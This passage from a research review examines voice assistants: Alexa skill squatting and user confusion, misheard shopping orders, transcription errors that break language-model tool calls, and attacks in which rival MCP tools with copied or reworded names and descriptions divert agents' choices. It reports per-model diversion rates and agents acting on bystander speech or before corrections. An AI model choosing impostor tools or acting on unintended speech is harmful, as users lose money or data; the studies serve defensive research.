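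Before the explanation, 62.4% of respondents agreed that "Everything Alexa says is programmed by Amazon", which is false. The team then showed a video in which someone opens a bedtime-story skill, which an outside developer could have made, and tells it the name Benji. Of the respondents, 41.4% said only Amazon would know the name. When the team asked people to explain their answers, only a quarter showed they understood that the developer receives such information directly.

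The recordings came next. Four of the five videos showed outside skills, two of which were easy or hard for telling reasons.

| Recording | What it really was | Share who identified it correctly |
|---|---|---|
| *Jeopardy!*, a quiz show, with its host's voice | Outside skill | 79.7% |
| Baseball scores | Outside skill | 33.3% |
| A request to turn on parental controls | Outside skill made by the researchers | 3.0% |
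| A message saying the device had lost its Wi-Fi connection | Outside skill made by the researchers | 11.4% |

*Jeopardy!* was the only one of these recordings with a different voice. The parental-control skill was harder to spot because nothing in it sounded wrong, and the only clue was that Alexa could not change parental controls by voice. Most people did not know what Alexa could do. For example, 79.3% thought they could check the Wi-Fi connection by voice and 90.7% thought they could mute the device that way, though neither was possible.

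The Wi-Fi message told listeners to hold down a button to reconnect, but doing so would have reset the device. Nearly nine in ten believed the message was genuine. When asked why, some students said it made sense for Alexa to need Wi-Fi, and some said they had heard the message before, even though the researchers had made it up.

According to a later version of the paper by Major and colleagues, an outside skill cannot change the colour of the device's light. The light flashes blue while a skill is running and orange in set-up mode, so a message about reconnecting the Wi-Fi should look suspicious if the light is blue. None of the students mentioned the light when they explained their answers, and the team concludes that it may not help much. The evidence for this is weak, because the students were explaining their answers to audio clips, which did not show the light.

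In one way, participants had an easier task than someone at home, who gets no warning that a message might be fake. The researchers had just explained what outside skills were, excluded 51 people who failed attention and comprehension checks, and asked the rest directly whether each message was real. But the participants were watching a stranger's conversation and had nothing to lose. A person whose own request has gone wrong might think harder about the reply, particularly if it asks for a password.

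### Does experience help?

Major and colleagues report that people who used Alexa more were worse at recognising outside skills. Among 41 participants who had owned a device for at least a year and used it several times a day, 22.0% recognised the baseball skill as an outside one, compared with 33.3% of all participants. After watching the bedtime-story video, 56.1% of these frequent users thought only Amazon knew the name.

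Another of their results suggests that frequent users were more inclined to answer "Amazon". In a different video, someone adds a rubber ball to their Amazon shopping cart, and only Amazon learns about it. Here 65.9% of frequent users answered correctly, compared with 46.8% of all participants. "Amazon" was the correct answer for this video, though it had been wrong for the story.

Even this is uncertain, because in the later version of the paper the differences between groups were statistically significant for only one question, whether Amazon programs everything Alexa says. On that question, 68.9% of owners were wrong, compared with about 56% of non-owners. But 101 of the 122 owners were Mechanical Turk workers, and answers differed far more clearly between workers and students than between owners and non-owners. The apparent effect of owning an Alexa may therefore be mostly a difference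 between students and online workers. The study does show that experience didn't make people noticeably better at spotting outside skills.

### Who people think is asking

Users who don't know who is speaking may not know who is asking for their data either. *Do Users Really Know Alexa?* (Zhang, Vardhan and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 124 Alexa users in 2020 and an experiment in which 41 others installed and tried real skills. When a skill's developer wants an address or phone number from the user's Amazon account, the store page shows a permission request. In the survey, 71% thought this request came from Amazon or Alexa, and nobody chose the correct answer, the skill's developer. Of 107 people who had linked another account to a skill, 100 thought Amazon or Alexa had asked them to.

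The interviews help explain this. One participant said, "I am talking to the Echo device and it is sold by Amazon", and added that the skill had come from Amazon's website too. It is understandable to assume from this that Amazon runs the skill, but Alexa also connects users to skills made by outside developers, and anyone with a developer account can make one.

A squatter would probably avoid the permission system and ask the user a question aloud. Amazon's only warning about this was a notice that a skill's content can change. The notice was behind a link on each skill's store page, which people who open a skill by voice never visit. None of the respondents had ever noticed or clicked the link. When Zhang, Vardhan and colleagues showed them the notice, 21 of the 124 understood it.

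The survey excluded people who added skills only by voice, because the permission and account-linking steps need a screen. That made sense for a study of on-screen warnings, but it left out the people most exposed to squatting. These people may understand the system less well than the respondents, since they have never seen a page with a developer's name on it.

A little evidence suggests that a suspicious question can put people off. Two participants in the experiment refused to install a skill, in both cases Wiffy, which stores Wi-Fi passwords. One of them was uneasy about giving such information to an unfamiliar app. Neither refused because of Amazon's warnings. A squatter would probably do better with a question that fits the target skill, such as a fake bank skill asking for an account number, than with one that would sound odd from any skill.

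### Later studies

*Alexa, Who Am I Speaking To?* used recordings that the researchers chose. In a later section of the research, *Hey Alexa, Who Am I Talking to?*, active Alexa users listened to and talked with real skills through the official Alexa app. Most again assumed that Amazon had made the third-party skills. They also could not tell which skill would open automatically in response to a request, which is closer to the problem of squatting. People who cannot predict which skill a phrase will open have little reason to be suspicious when an unexpected one does. The team also tested spoken cues that tell users what type of skill they are using, and reports that they would help.

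Children's skills have a similar problem. The team that built SkillBot, a program that converses with skills automatically, collected replies from 3,434 Alexa skills and found 4,487 spoken commands that more than one skill accepted. Of these, 581 worked for both a children's skill and one not meant for children, and Alexa sometimes picked the latter. The researchers also showed parents some skills from the "Kids" section of Amazon's store that had inappropriate content or asked personal questions. Many parents did not believe that these skills were meant for families.

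Sabir, S.B. and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 current Alexa users about the privacy features they would want when a voice interface asks for personal information, as a basis for designing spoken notices. A sample of that size is good for collecting ideas but cannot show how common they are.

All these studies concern skills. Nobody appears to have run a similar test on voice agents, and the results may not carry over to them. A user who says "open Capital One" can compare the reply with the name they asked for, but someone who asks a voice agent to check a balance without naming a service has no name to compare. They may hear only the agent's summary of what some tool returned.

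## Spoken orders for the wrong product

Shopping is built into Alexa, so an order for batteries or toothpaste does not depend on an outside skill. The recogniser still has to transcribe the product's name, and Amazon then has to find that product in a huge catalogue. A mistake at either step can cost the user money even if nobody meant any harm.

### From a request to one product

Alexa treats an order as a search. When someone says "Alexa, buy me a hiking backpack", Amazon's servers pass the transcript to the shop's search engine, which finds matching products and ranks them. The website would show a page of results, but a speaker usually offers one product. *Alexa, in you, I trust!* (Dash, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2022) records Alexa's reply to this request in Amazon's Indian store. Alexa named a green 75-litre backpack from AmazonBasics, Amazon's own brand, gave the price as 2,824 rupees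 and put the backpack in the cart. To buy it, the customer only had to say "order it now".

The recogniser can mistake a product's name for something that sounds like it. *Revisiting the Boundary between ASR and NLU* (2021) describes a Google recogniser that turned "stair light on" into "sterilite on". Sterilite makes plastic storage boxes, so the same error in a shopping request would start a search for boxes. Even with a perfect transcript, the ranking can favour a product the customer would not have picked from a list.

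### Speech errors in product searches

A website suggests completions while people type, which can correct a brand or size before they search. A speaker cannot do this. As a result, spoken shopping queries contain more wrong brands and quantities, according to Gamzu, Haikin and Halabi (2020), in *Query Rewriting for Voice Shopping Null Queries*. The three worked at Amazon and studied null queries, which are searches that return no product. They give these illustrations of how a recogniser causes them:

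| Customer wants | Recogniser writes |
|---|---|
| epilepsy bracelets | apple upci uhhh bracelets |
| BSN Amino X, a sports supplement | psn amino x |
| CoQ10 vitamin | kokyu 10 vitamin |
| Weleda children's toothpaste | willie the children's toothpaste |

To fix such searches, Gamzu and colleagues built an index of tens of millions of earlier queries that had often led customers to buy a product or add one to the cart. Their system finds queries in the index that resemble the new one in wording, spelling or sound, and a model picks the best substitute. For "kitten maja strips", matching by spelling led to a mat for cat litter, and matching by whole words led to a brand of soap. Matching by sound led to Keto-Mojo blood test strips, presumably what the customer wanted.

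In a month-long trial with customers, a version of this system cut null queries by 40.5% compared with one that matched whole words. Purchases and other positive actions rose by 1.7% across all voice shopping. Gamzu and colleagues kept the absolute numbers confidential, so outsiders can't tell how common null queries were.

A null query is a fairly harmless error, because the customer ends up with nothing. The system uses a substitute only when the original search fails, so it does not correct a misheard request that matches some other real product. The drop in null queries therefore does not show whether fewer people were offered the wrong product. The repair could even add some wrong offers. Amazon's reviewers rated a substitute as a partial match if it led to the right type of product without the requested brand. Another brand of children's toothpaste is less suitable for a customer who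 asked for Weleda than for one who would accept any brand.

Another Amazon team, Zhou, Bao and Campbell (2022), studied voice searches for videos in *Phonetic Embedding for ASR Robustness in Entity Resolution*, using almost seven million pairs of a request and the title that people then watched. In 15.9% of the pairs, the two were written differently but were at most five phonemes apart. This is not a rate of mishearing, because five phonemes is a generous limit that would treat "Up" and "Jaws" as similar, and because the pairs include only searches where people found a video on a screen, not those where they gave up.

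The team's best method, which compares titles by sound as well as meaning, made 49.9% fewer errors on videos than matching the words alone, and 35.3% fewer on books. An error meant that the right title was missing from the first five results, but a smart speaker that offers only one title needs the right one to come first.

*Building Accurate Low Latency ASR for Streaming Voice Search* (2023) found that about 62% of its recogniser's mistakes were harmless to the search, usually because they affected a minor word or turned a singular into a plural. But when the system itself judged whether a speaker had finished, it cut off 2.24% of requests at a pause, and in about half of these the missing words could have improved the results. Someone who says "batteries", pauses and adds "twelve pack" could therefore get the wrong quantity.

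### The product Alexa picks

Dash and colleagues compared the single product Alexa offers with the search results on Amazon's Indian website. They had a synthetic voice ask an Echo Dot for 1,000 popular products and searched the website for each one at the same time, from the same account. Alexa put the website's top result, not counting adverts, in the cart only 32% of the time. When they repeated 100 of the searches 14 times over two weeks, the figure was 35%.

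Alexa usually gave a reason for its choice.

| Alexa's reason | Requests | Product was the website's top result | Product was not on the first page |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Amazon's Choice" | 662 | 39% | 8% |
| "a top result" | 251 | 19% | 26% |

Of the 100 people the team surveyed, 62% took "a top result" to mean the first result and another 33% took it to mean one of the first five. Dash and colleagues emphasise that 81% of the products Alexa called "a top result" were not the first result. That is a little unfair, because the phrase allows for more than one. But 52% were not in the first five either, which is harder to defend. Amazon describes its "Choice" products as highly rated and well priced. All 662 had at least four stars out of five, but only 23% were among the five cheapest on the page.

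To estimate what this means for sellers, the team assumed that 35% of shoppers click the first result, 35% of the rest click the second, and so on. Compared with the first result, a product at position *r* on the website then gets 0.65 to the power *r* − 1 of the attention. Alexa gives its chosen product all the attention, so the gap is

$$1 - 0.65^{\,r-1}$$

The gap is 0 if Alexa picks the first result, 0.35 if it picks the second and 0.82 if it picks the fifth. The average gap was 0.52, and it was 0.68 when Alexa called the product "a top result".

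To test which product people prefer, the team took 30 requests for which Alexa's pick differed from the website's top result and showed each participant ten of the pairs, with prices and ratings. Participants chose the website's top result 73% of the time, often because they knew the brand. Most of them were men in their twenties, and they could compare the two products side by side, which a person talking to a speaker can't do.

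The audit does not establish why Alexa's choices differed. Mishearing some of the synthetic requests could also have led Alexa to choose a different product. Dash and colleagues left it to later work to determine whether Alexa favours Amazon's own brands. The answer would matter to competition regulators, and *Antitrust, Amazon, and Algorithmic Auditing* (2024) describes the audit in that context.

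Sales records can't show which product was the right one either. Amazon Science's *Why do customers buy seemingly irrelevant products?* describes people who asked Alexa to "buy burgers". Reviewers judged Angus burgers relevant and a press for making stuffed burgers irrelevant, yet these customers occasionally bought the press and never the burgers. Some may have liked the press better, and others may have agreed to buy something they hadn't heard properly. The Amazon researchers also found that always offering the relevant product led to fewer purchases than the best mix of relevant and irrelevant ones, so a shop that ranks by sales has a reason to offer something other than what the customer asked for.

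Haramaty, Karnin and colleagues (2023) note in *Extended conversion* that voice shoppers often do nothing after a request that would show whether it succeeded, and that some finish the purchase on another device. None of these studies reports how often people buy the wrong product by voice.

### Could a seller exploit the errors?

A dishonest seller could in principle copy skill squatters by choosing a brand name that Alexa confuses with a popular one. None of the shopping studies tests this. They provide evidence of errors and of commercial influence on what Alexa offers, but not of attacks.

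The seller would also face obstacles that a squatter does not. The product would have to rank first, probably against a brand with a long sales history. Alexa normally reads out the title and price before the customer agrees, although hearing the title helps little if the two brands sound the same. A successful seller would earn only the profit on the sale, while a fake bank skill could collect account details.

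Sellers can buy adverts instead. In *Order a pizza or buy concert tickets* (2026), Amazon Ads announced adverts in Alexa+ that let people buy without leaving the advert. In its pitch to advertisers, the company cites a customer telling Alexa that they need a lamp for their child's room as an advertising opportunity.

### The dollhouse orders

News reports describe orders that nobody meant to place. The Register's *TV anchor says live on-air 'Alexa, order me a dollhouse'* (2017) reported that in January 2017 a six-year-old in Texas asked her parents' Echo, "Can you play dollhouse with me and get me a dollhouse?" A $160 dollhouse and four pounds of sugar cookies arrived. When a San Diego television station covered the story, presenter Jim Patton said "Alexa ordered me a dollhouse", and viewers complained that their Echos had tried to order one. Hackett (2017), in *Amazon Echo's Alexa Went Dollhouse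 Crazy*, reported that "a handful" of people had complained and that Patton did not think any of the viewers' orders went through.

In February 2017 the fact-checking site Snopes looked for viewers who had received an unwanted dollhouse and found none, although retellings of the story described the attempted orders as deliveries. Snopes also had doubts about the child's order, because the family's log appeared to show Alexa replying that it could not find an answer, and because Alexa shuffled songs by Bauhaus when Snopes tried the child's words. Amazon told Snopes that Alexa places an order only after the customer says yes.

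The failed test is weak evidence against the family's story. Amazon could have changed how Alexa handled such requests in the intervening month, and a six-year-old who wants a dollhouse may well say yes when asked.

If their details are accurate, reports like these can show that a kind of accident is possible, but not how often it happens. Nobody knows how many Echos were within earshot of the broadcast, and a story about a dollhouse is more likely to reach the news than one about the wrong batteries. In the San Diego case, Alexa apparently recognized "dollhouse" correctly, but it couldn't tell a presenter from a customer, and voice purchasing was on by default.

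### Buying by voice in 2026

The basic steps for ordering from Amazon's own shop have changed little. Amazon's *Place Orders with Alexa* tells customers to say "Order" and the item. Alexa then adds a selection to the cart and prompts them to complete the purchase. Amazon's *What Do I Need to Place Orders with Alexa?* explains that orders use the default address and payment settings. With Alexa+, customers can also say "Buy [item] now" or "Reorder [product name]", according to Amazon's *Shopping with Alexa+*. Customers can require a spoken code or limit purchases to recognised voices, but both settings are optional.

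A screen restores some of the choice that shoppers lose when they order through a speaker. Since May 2026, Alexa+ customers with the two largest Echo Show devices have been able to browse the full store by voice or touch. Amazon says that customers complete purchases on Echo Shows at three times the rate they did with the original Alexa, but it does not say how many of those orders customers cancel or return.

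Some purchases no longer require the customer to be present at payment. Alexa for Shopping, which Amazon introduced the same month, can buy an item automatically when it reaches a price the customer has set. Its Buy for Me feature completes purchases at other online stores using the customer's main address and credit card. If Alexa gets the brand or price wrong when the customer sets up an automatic purchase, the customer may not find out until the order goes through.

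Alexa+ also works with outside companies, and Wilmot (2026), in *Alexa+ just got a major free update*, lists Ticketmaster, OpenTable, Uber and Expedia among those it already supported. Companies that connect to Alexa+ can take payment through Amazon Wallet, and Amazon (2026) names Fandango, Priceline and Taskrabbit among those that plan to do so this year. Amazon tells developers that customers can "book, order, pay, and confirm" in conversation, without Alexa sending them to another app or website. In October, Wilmot (2026) reported in *Your Echo smart speaker can now book your holiday* that within weeks customers would also be able to book flights, hotels and car rental through the travel company eDreams ODIGEO.

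Mistakes with these bookings, such as a flight on the wrong date, may be harder to undo than mistaken orders for physical products. In 2017 Amazon told Snopes that customers could return physical products ordered through Alexa for free. For bookings, according to Amazon's *How Third-Party Services Work with Alexa+*, the outside company emails a confirmation afterward, and customers have to contact that company if they have a problem. For someone using a speaker without a screen, the email may be the first time they see the date and destination in writing.

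## Mishearing in assistants built on language models

A skill squatter relies on users saying a service's name. Alexa+ and Google's Gemini can also choose a service from what the user wants done, so a misheard name matters less than it did in 2018. But they can still get other details wrong, such as a date or an amount, and can now make a real booking based on the mistake.

### How Alexa+ and Gemini choose a service

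According to Amazon, Alexa+ uses an outside service when the user's request matches what that service can do. *Introducing AI-native SDKs for Alexa+* (Yoshitake, 2025) lists Grubhub and Yelp among the first partners.

Amazon offers companies two main ways to connect. One is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for AI agents to find and use tools that other companies run. A company puts its tools on an MCP server, each with a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema that lists the inputs it accepts. The agent reads these to decide which tool to call.

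For some kinds of service, including ticketing and ride booking, a company can instead connect its system to a conversation that Amazon has already designed. That should leave an impostor less room than an Alexa skill, whose developer writes every reply. Getting access is also harder than publishing a skill, since Amazon says in *Build for Alexa+* that it works with "select partners".

On Android phones, Gemini uses functions that app developers make available on the device. Android Developers Blog (2026) gives the example of a Galaxy S26 owner who asks, by voice or text, "Show me pictures of my cat from Samsung Gallery". Gemini finds the right function in the Gallery app and shows the photos in its own window. This user names the app, much as an Alexa user names a skill. Android Developers' *Overview of AppFunctions* also includes a request that names no app, for a playlist of the year's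 top jazz albums.

The app's developer writes the description that Gemini reads, and can do so in a comment above the function in the app's code. The function runs on the phone, so the app must already be installed. Both documents cover Android devices, not smart speakers.

### The end of Google's voice apps

Google's equivalent of skills no longer exists. On 13 June 2022, Google announced that it would close Conversational Actions, the voice apps that outside developers had built for Google Assistant, according to *Google Assistant Actions (Voice Apps) to Sunset*. Google's *Conversational Actions sunset overview* set the closing date as 13 June 2023. After that, according to Google, phrases such as "Talk to…" no longer opened games and stories from outside developers on speakers, smart displays or phones. Voice control of smart homes and media largely continued.

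Google's stated reasons for ending Conversational Actions were commercial. Android Central's *Google to sunset Assistant's Conversational Actions as focus shifts to App Actions* reported that Google wanted developers to concentrate on their Android apps instead of building a separate voice-only product. It directed them to App Actions, which let a voice command open a particular feature of an Android app. Engadget's *Google will expand the usefulness of voice commands beyond Android phones* reported that Assistant could suggest an app even when the command named none, and could send people who lacked the app to its Play Store page.

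The closure also removed the target of the squatting attacks that Zhang, Mi and colleagues demonstrated on Google Assistant in 2018. Alexa's skills, however, are still available.

### Which misheard words break a tool call

Wang and colleagues built a test, SpeechEvalX, to find out which transcription errors change what an agent does. It has 594 spoken requests in English from two existing benchmarks. The right response is a single tool call for 540 of them and no call for the other 54. Three recognisers transcribed the requests, and a language model read each transcript and produced a call. A call counted as correct only if the tool and all the arguments were right.

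| Transcript | Word error rate | Right tool chosen | Whole response correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0% | 91.3% | 82.3% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 6.3% | 86.9% | 74.9% |
| SenseVoice-Small | 7.2% | 86.1% | 73.2% |
| Paraformer-large | 8.1% | 85.2% | 71.9% |

Mishearing therefore cost 7 to 10 points, and the language model failed on nearly 18% of requests even when it had every word.

Word error rate counts every word equally, but some words matter more to an agent than others. The team's example is "Set the temperature to 22". If the recogniser writes "a" for "the", the agent's call stays the same, but if it writes "32" for "22", the agent sets the temperature ten degrees too high. Both transcripts have the same word error rate, with one wrong word out of five.

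Wang and colleagues made this comparison systematically. They found 210 requests in which they could change one word of each of seven types, such as a number, a name or a negation, and ran every altered version through the same model. Some changes broke a call that had been correct, and a few happened to correct one that had been wrong. The net loss for a type of word is

$$L = \frac{\text{calls broken} - \text{calls corrected}}{210}$$

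| Type of word changed | Calls broken | Calls corrected | Net loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 58 | 4 | 25.7 |
| Number, date or time | 51 | 5 | 21.9 |
| Name of a person, place, company or product | 40 | 4 | 17.1 |
| Word that signals the kind of request | 30 | 4 | 12.4 |
| Other value the tool needs | 24 | 4 | 9.5 |
| Function word, such as "the" | 8 | 2 | 2.9 |
| Anything else | 5 | 2 | 1.4 |

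The researchers chose these errors, so the table shows how much damage each kind does but not how often it happens. The recognisers' own mistakes give some idea of their frequency. Their transcripts contained errors in function words 201 times, in names 128 times, in numbers 104 times and in negations only 42 times. The call failed in 48% of the transcripts with a negation error, 34% of those with a wrong number and 9% of those with a wrong function word. Some transcripts had several errors and count more than once, so these percentages don't isolate the effect of each kind of error.

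Across the seven types, the altered words broke 216 calls. In 103 of them (47.7%), the model chose the right tool but filled in a wrong value. In 42 (19.4%), it chose the wrong tool, the closest error in this test to opening the wrong skill. Those 42 calls were about 3% of the 1,470 altered requests.

The two models in the study, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, are small and date from 2024. They had similar net losses for negations, at 25.7 and 23.3 points. A stronger model would probably choose tools better and recover the meaning of more garbled sentences. But a model that receives only the transcript cannot detect that "32" should have been "22" unless something else in the conversation rules out "32".

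### The same requests typed and spoken

Newer models' scores drop less when a request arrives as speech. *From Text to Voice* used synthetic voices to read out two written benchmarks, keeping the requests, tools and correct answers the same. In one benchmark, all 313 requests need a tool call. Three recent models received these requests as typed text, as audio, and as transcripts from a separate speech recogniser. The scores include partial credit for text arguments that are close to the correct ones.

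| | Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | GPT-Realtime-1.5 | Qwen3-Omni |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score, typed | 73.0 | 64.0 | 62.2 |
| Score, sound given directly to the model | 70.4 | 59.2 | 60.4 |
| Score, transcribed first | 71.3 | 58.8 | 58.9 |
| **Causes of new failures with sound** | | | |
| Wrong value in an argument | 57.2% | 54.3% | 39.5% |
| Wrong decision about using a tool at all | 25.8% | 37.4% | 30.4% |
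| Wrong tool | 11.8% | 5.5% | 15.5% |
| Missing or invalid arguments | 5.2% | 2.8% | 14.6% |

Transcribing first helped Gemini slightly and hurt the other two, so neither design was consistently better. As in SpeechEvalX, wrong values were the most common failure, and wrong tools were much rarer.

The new failures are requests that a model got exactly right when typed and wrong when spoken. Gemini had 229 of them among 1,878 spoken versions, or 12%, although its score fell by only 2.6 points. Partial credit may explain some of the difference between these figures. Chance may explain more, because the researchers let the models vary their answers where the software allowed it, and a model can fail on a second attempt at the same request.

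Vague wording lowered scores far more than speaking the requests did. When the researchers rewrote the typed requests to be less specific, Qwen3-Omni's score fell from 62.2 to 37.6, and the score of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a text model, fell from 75.9 to 61.0. Background noise from places such as cafés and buses made only a modest difference to Qwen3-Omni, the only model they tested with it.

The other benchmark includes requests that need no tool. Qwen3-Omni recognised 92.7% of the requests that needed a tool call but only 43.9% of those that did not, so it often acted when it should have replied or asked a question. GPT-Realtime-1.5 was more balanced, at 85.2% and 73.1%. An agent that acts too readily is a particular problem in a room where it also picks up speech meant for someone else.

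All of this speech was synthetic and clearly pronounced. The researchers consider the test optimistic and expect real callers to be harder to understand.

### British accents and questions about spending

In *Mind the Accent Gap*, Haq, Rudovic and colleagues (2026) at the British bank NatWest recorded 90 people asking questions about their finances, such as how much they had spent at a shop last year. They kept 2,919 recordings, spread fairly evenly among Scottish, southern English, other British and non-British speakers. Various speech recognisers transcribed the recordings, and one language model, Gemma 4, turned the transcripts into tool calls.

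Even with clean recordings, 21.9% of the calls were wrong. A third of the failures involved the time period, and others involved a comparison or a grouping. The measure the customer asked about was wrong in only 0.7% of them. The recognisers mostly got numbers of days right, but they tended to transcribe "60" as "sixteen" or "six". A customer who asked about the last 60 days could get a total for 16 or 6 days, with nothing in the answer to suggest a mistake.

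The most dangerous transcription errors are those that leave a sensible sentence. Some less accurate transcripts did less harm. One recogniser turned "How much have I spent at Tesco last year?" into "Hi Monte Santesco last year". The language model could not interpret this and did not call the tool, so the customer would know to ask again.

The recognisers often got words wrong that matter to a bank. Across the recognisers and recording conditions, they transcribed the name of one common retailer correctly in 56.3% of cases and produced 197 different versions of it. "Last quarter" appeared word for word in 43.3% of transcripts, and occasionally it became "last water".

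For most recognisers, word error rates for the best and worst accent groups differed by less than three percentage points. The large exception was a version of Qwen3-ASR that processed speech in one-second pieces, as a live assistant might. Its word error rate was 22.2% for Scottish speakers and about 13% for the others. When the same model processed whole recordings, its error rate was 10% to 12% for every group. Cutting the speech into pieces evidently reduced accuracy much more for Scottish speakers than for anyone else, so a company that tested only complete recordings would have missed the problem.

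The error rate also did not reliably predict which speakers got wrong answers. With every recogniser, the "other British" group, which combined Welsh, Northern Irish, Yorkshire, Manchester and Midlands speakers, had the lowest share of correct tool calls in most conditions. The group's average can't show which of these accents lowered its score.

### Names and codes in whole phone calls

In a conversation, unlike with a single request, an agent can ask again. *EVA-Bench* simulates complete phone calls in which a program plays a caller with a task, such as changing a flight. The call succeeds only if the company's database ends up in exactly the right state. *EVA-Bench* tested 12 agents on 213 scenarios, five times each.

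Among the seven cascade agents, those whose recognisers got more names, dates and codes right tended to succeed on a larger share of calls (the correlation was 0.93, but seven systems is a small sample). Agents that got fewer than 70% of these details right completed 37% of tasks, compared with 60% for the rest. The language model mattered too. Of two agents with the same recogniser, the one using GPT-5.4 completed 61% of tasks and the one using the smaller GPT-5.4 mini completed 47%.

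A French accent cut the cascade agents' task completion by an average of 10 points, and by 17 for the worst-affected agent. The three agents that worked directly from sound showed no significant loss of accuracy. With an accent and coffee-shop noise together, the cascade agents lost 19 points and the direct ones no more than five on average. This is the best evidence so far that working directly from sound helps agents cope with how people speak, although it comes from only three such systems and one simulated accent.

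The agents also made phonetic mistakes when they spoke. GPT-Realtime-1.5 read the facility code IXC aloud as "IXP" in two consecutive replies, and changed a D to a B in a policy number. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live read ZS as "VS". These letters are easy to confuse by ear, but the agents had the correct codes and still said them wrong. A caller cannot tell from the context that a code is wrong, so an agent can do everything correctly in the database and still give the caller a useless confirmation number. A caller who repeats the code later may pass the mistake on to another agent.

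### Bystanders and late corrections

An agent can also hear every word and still follow the wrong instruction. *Voice Agents Under Acoustic Stress* (Ivry, Chang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a package for "fifteen Oak Street". Noise can turn "fifteen" into "fifty". A bystander who says "fifty" at the wrong moment can cause the same error, because assistants sometimes take another person's remark for a correction by the user. If the user says "fifty, sorry, fifteen", an agent may place the order before it hears the correction.

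The last of these is partly a matter of speed. Callers dislike long silences, so designers have a reason to let an agent start work as soon as a request seems complete. Ivry and colleagues describe a benchmark in which an early tool call used the old destination although the user had corrected it. An agent that understands the correction a second later has already made the call.

Other tests check whether an agent acts only when it should. Negi and colleagues describe one in which the correct response to a remark may be silence, a reply or a tool call, depending on who is speaking and to whom. An agent can pick the right tool for a command it should have ignored. Recognising the speaker's voice does not solve this, since the agent may recognise a guest who isn't allowed to spend the owner's money.

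Few studies check what an assistant did in response to a request. Of the 91 evaluations that Negi and colleagues analysed in detail, only 13 checked what had changed in a database or which actions the agent had carried out. Of the 21 that measured whether a task succeeded, five used real human speech. Measuring only tool selection can also miss errors in the calls. In one published report they examined, an agent scored 82.5% for tool selection but got only 33.0% of the calls exactly right.

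### Rival tools with copied descriptions

When an agent chooses services by their descriptions, each service competes with whatever other developers write about theirs. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, calls the use of deceptive names and descriptions the "typosquatting of the agentic era".

Anbiaee, Dadkhah and Ghorbani (2026), in *When Tool Names Are Not Identities*, tested how much each part of a tool's listing affects whether a model chooses it. They connected a model to two MCP servers. One offered the genuine tool, which fetched a dataset and stored it. The other belonged to a simulated attacker and offered a rival tool, whose name, description and inputs the researchers varied. They typed ten versions of the same request, five times each, and counted how often five models chose the rival.

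| What the rival had in common with the real tool | DeepSeek V3 | Qwen3.7 Max | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name only | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Name and description | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Name and inputs | 28% | 40% | 12% | 60% | 0% |
| Description and inputs | 22% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Name, description and inputs | 100% | 100% | 100% | 84% | 6% |
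| Name, and a similar description that claimed official approval | 56% | 18% | 4% | 2% | 0% |
| Inputs, and a similar description that claimed official approval | 50% | 20% | 4% | 42% | 0% |
| Name and inputs, and a similar description that claimed official approval | 100% | 100% | 96% | 70% | 26% |

Copying a real tool's name had almost no effect by itself, whereas in skill squatting on Alexa a similar-sounding name could be enough. The rival tool usually also had to accept the inputs the request required, although DeepSeek V3 chose one that did not in 56% of trials when the rival had the real tool's name and claimed official approval. Models chose rivals with unrelated names much less often, but four of the five chose one at least occasionally when it accepted the right inputs and sounded official, and DeepSeek V3 did so half the time.

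When the two listings matched, Claude Sonnet 5 asked the user which tool to use in 94% of trials and Gemini did so in 16%. The other three models chose the rival every time. Matching listings should attract about the same number of calls, so something else, perhaps the order of the list, must have influenced the choice. The 100% figures are therefore better evidence that these models don't notice the conflict than that they prefer a copy to the original. Half of the requests stressed the trusted destination or the intended provider, but this did not help.

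The software around the model can cause the same error. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) found that when two tools had the same name, the code editor Cursor always ran the first, even if the model had picked the second. *MCPSecBench* (2025) tested a malicious tool with a name almost identical to that of a genuine one, and all three programs tested chose the malicious tool. *MCPSecBench* attributes this to the similar name, but that is doubtful, because Anbiaee and colleagues found that a tool with a matching name was rarely chosen unless something else in its listing also fitted the request.

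An attacker can draw requests to a tool by rewording its name and description, without closely copying anything. In *ToolTweak* (2025), this raised the share of requests a tool received from about 20% to as much as 81%, depending on the model. In *Spoofing the Toolbox* (Dai, Sun and Tao, 2026), changing only the description diverted an average of 83% of choices, and people who read the altered descriptions could not tell them from honest ones. An honest company could use the same kind of wording to win customers from a competitor, which makes it hard to distinguish an attack from advertising.

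### Whether squatting carries over

All of these tests of rival tools used typed requests. The spoken benchmarks described above measure wrong values and wrong tools, but none was designed to include a rival service with an easily confused name. There is good evidence that agents mishear and that a misleading listing can divert them, but these studies do not measure the two together.

Mishearing could still make it easier to divert a request. If a user names a company and the recogniser garbles the name, the agent has to rely on the rest of the request, which may fit several services equally well. But a language model might also do better than the old Alexa, because it can work out from context that "capital won" probably means a bank. Which effect is larger would depend on the services available, and a test could measure this by giving an agent two similar services and playing it the kind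 of recordings that Kumar and colleagues used.

For now, the attacker's main obstacle on the big consumer assistants is getting a service or app connected to them. Amazon selects the companies it works with on Alexa+ and lets customers link outside services to the assistant. On Android, the attacker's app has to be on the phone. These steps work much like enabling a skill, which kept the wrong skill from opening in the *SkillFence* trials. Agents that connect to any public MCP server have no such check unless their owner decides which servers to allow.

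*Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks that hide commands in sound. These attacks are a separate problem because the attacker supplies the instruction, whereas a squatter waits for the user to give one.

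## Defences in the store and the assistant

A store can stop a squatter by rejecting the skill's name. If it accepts the name, reviewers can still test the skill, software can limit which skills open on a person's account, and the assistant can monitor a running skill for signs of imitation.

### Comparing a new name with existing ones

Zhang, Mi and colleagues proposed that stores run a scanner like theirs on each new skill before publishing it, and flag any name too close to an existing one. Kumar and colleagues also suggested comparing names by sound.

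It is hard to decide how similar two skill names can be before the store should reject one. In the 2017 scan, raising the limit from 0 to 1 increased the number of Alexa skills with a differently spelled rival from 531 to 2,630, with 3.7 rivals each on average. Most of the developers had probably just chosen a name like "cat fact" when "cat facts" existed. A rule that strict would reject many of their skills and would probably still allow an attack name like "Florida state quiz".

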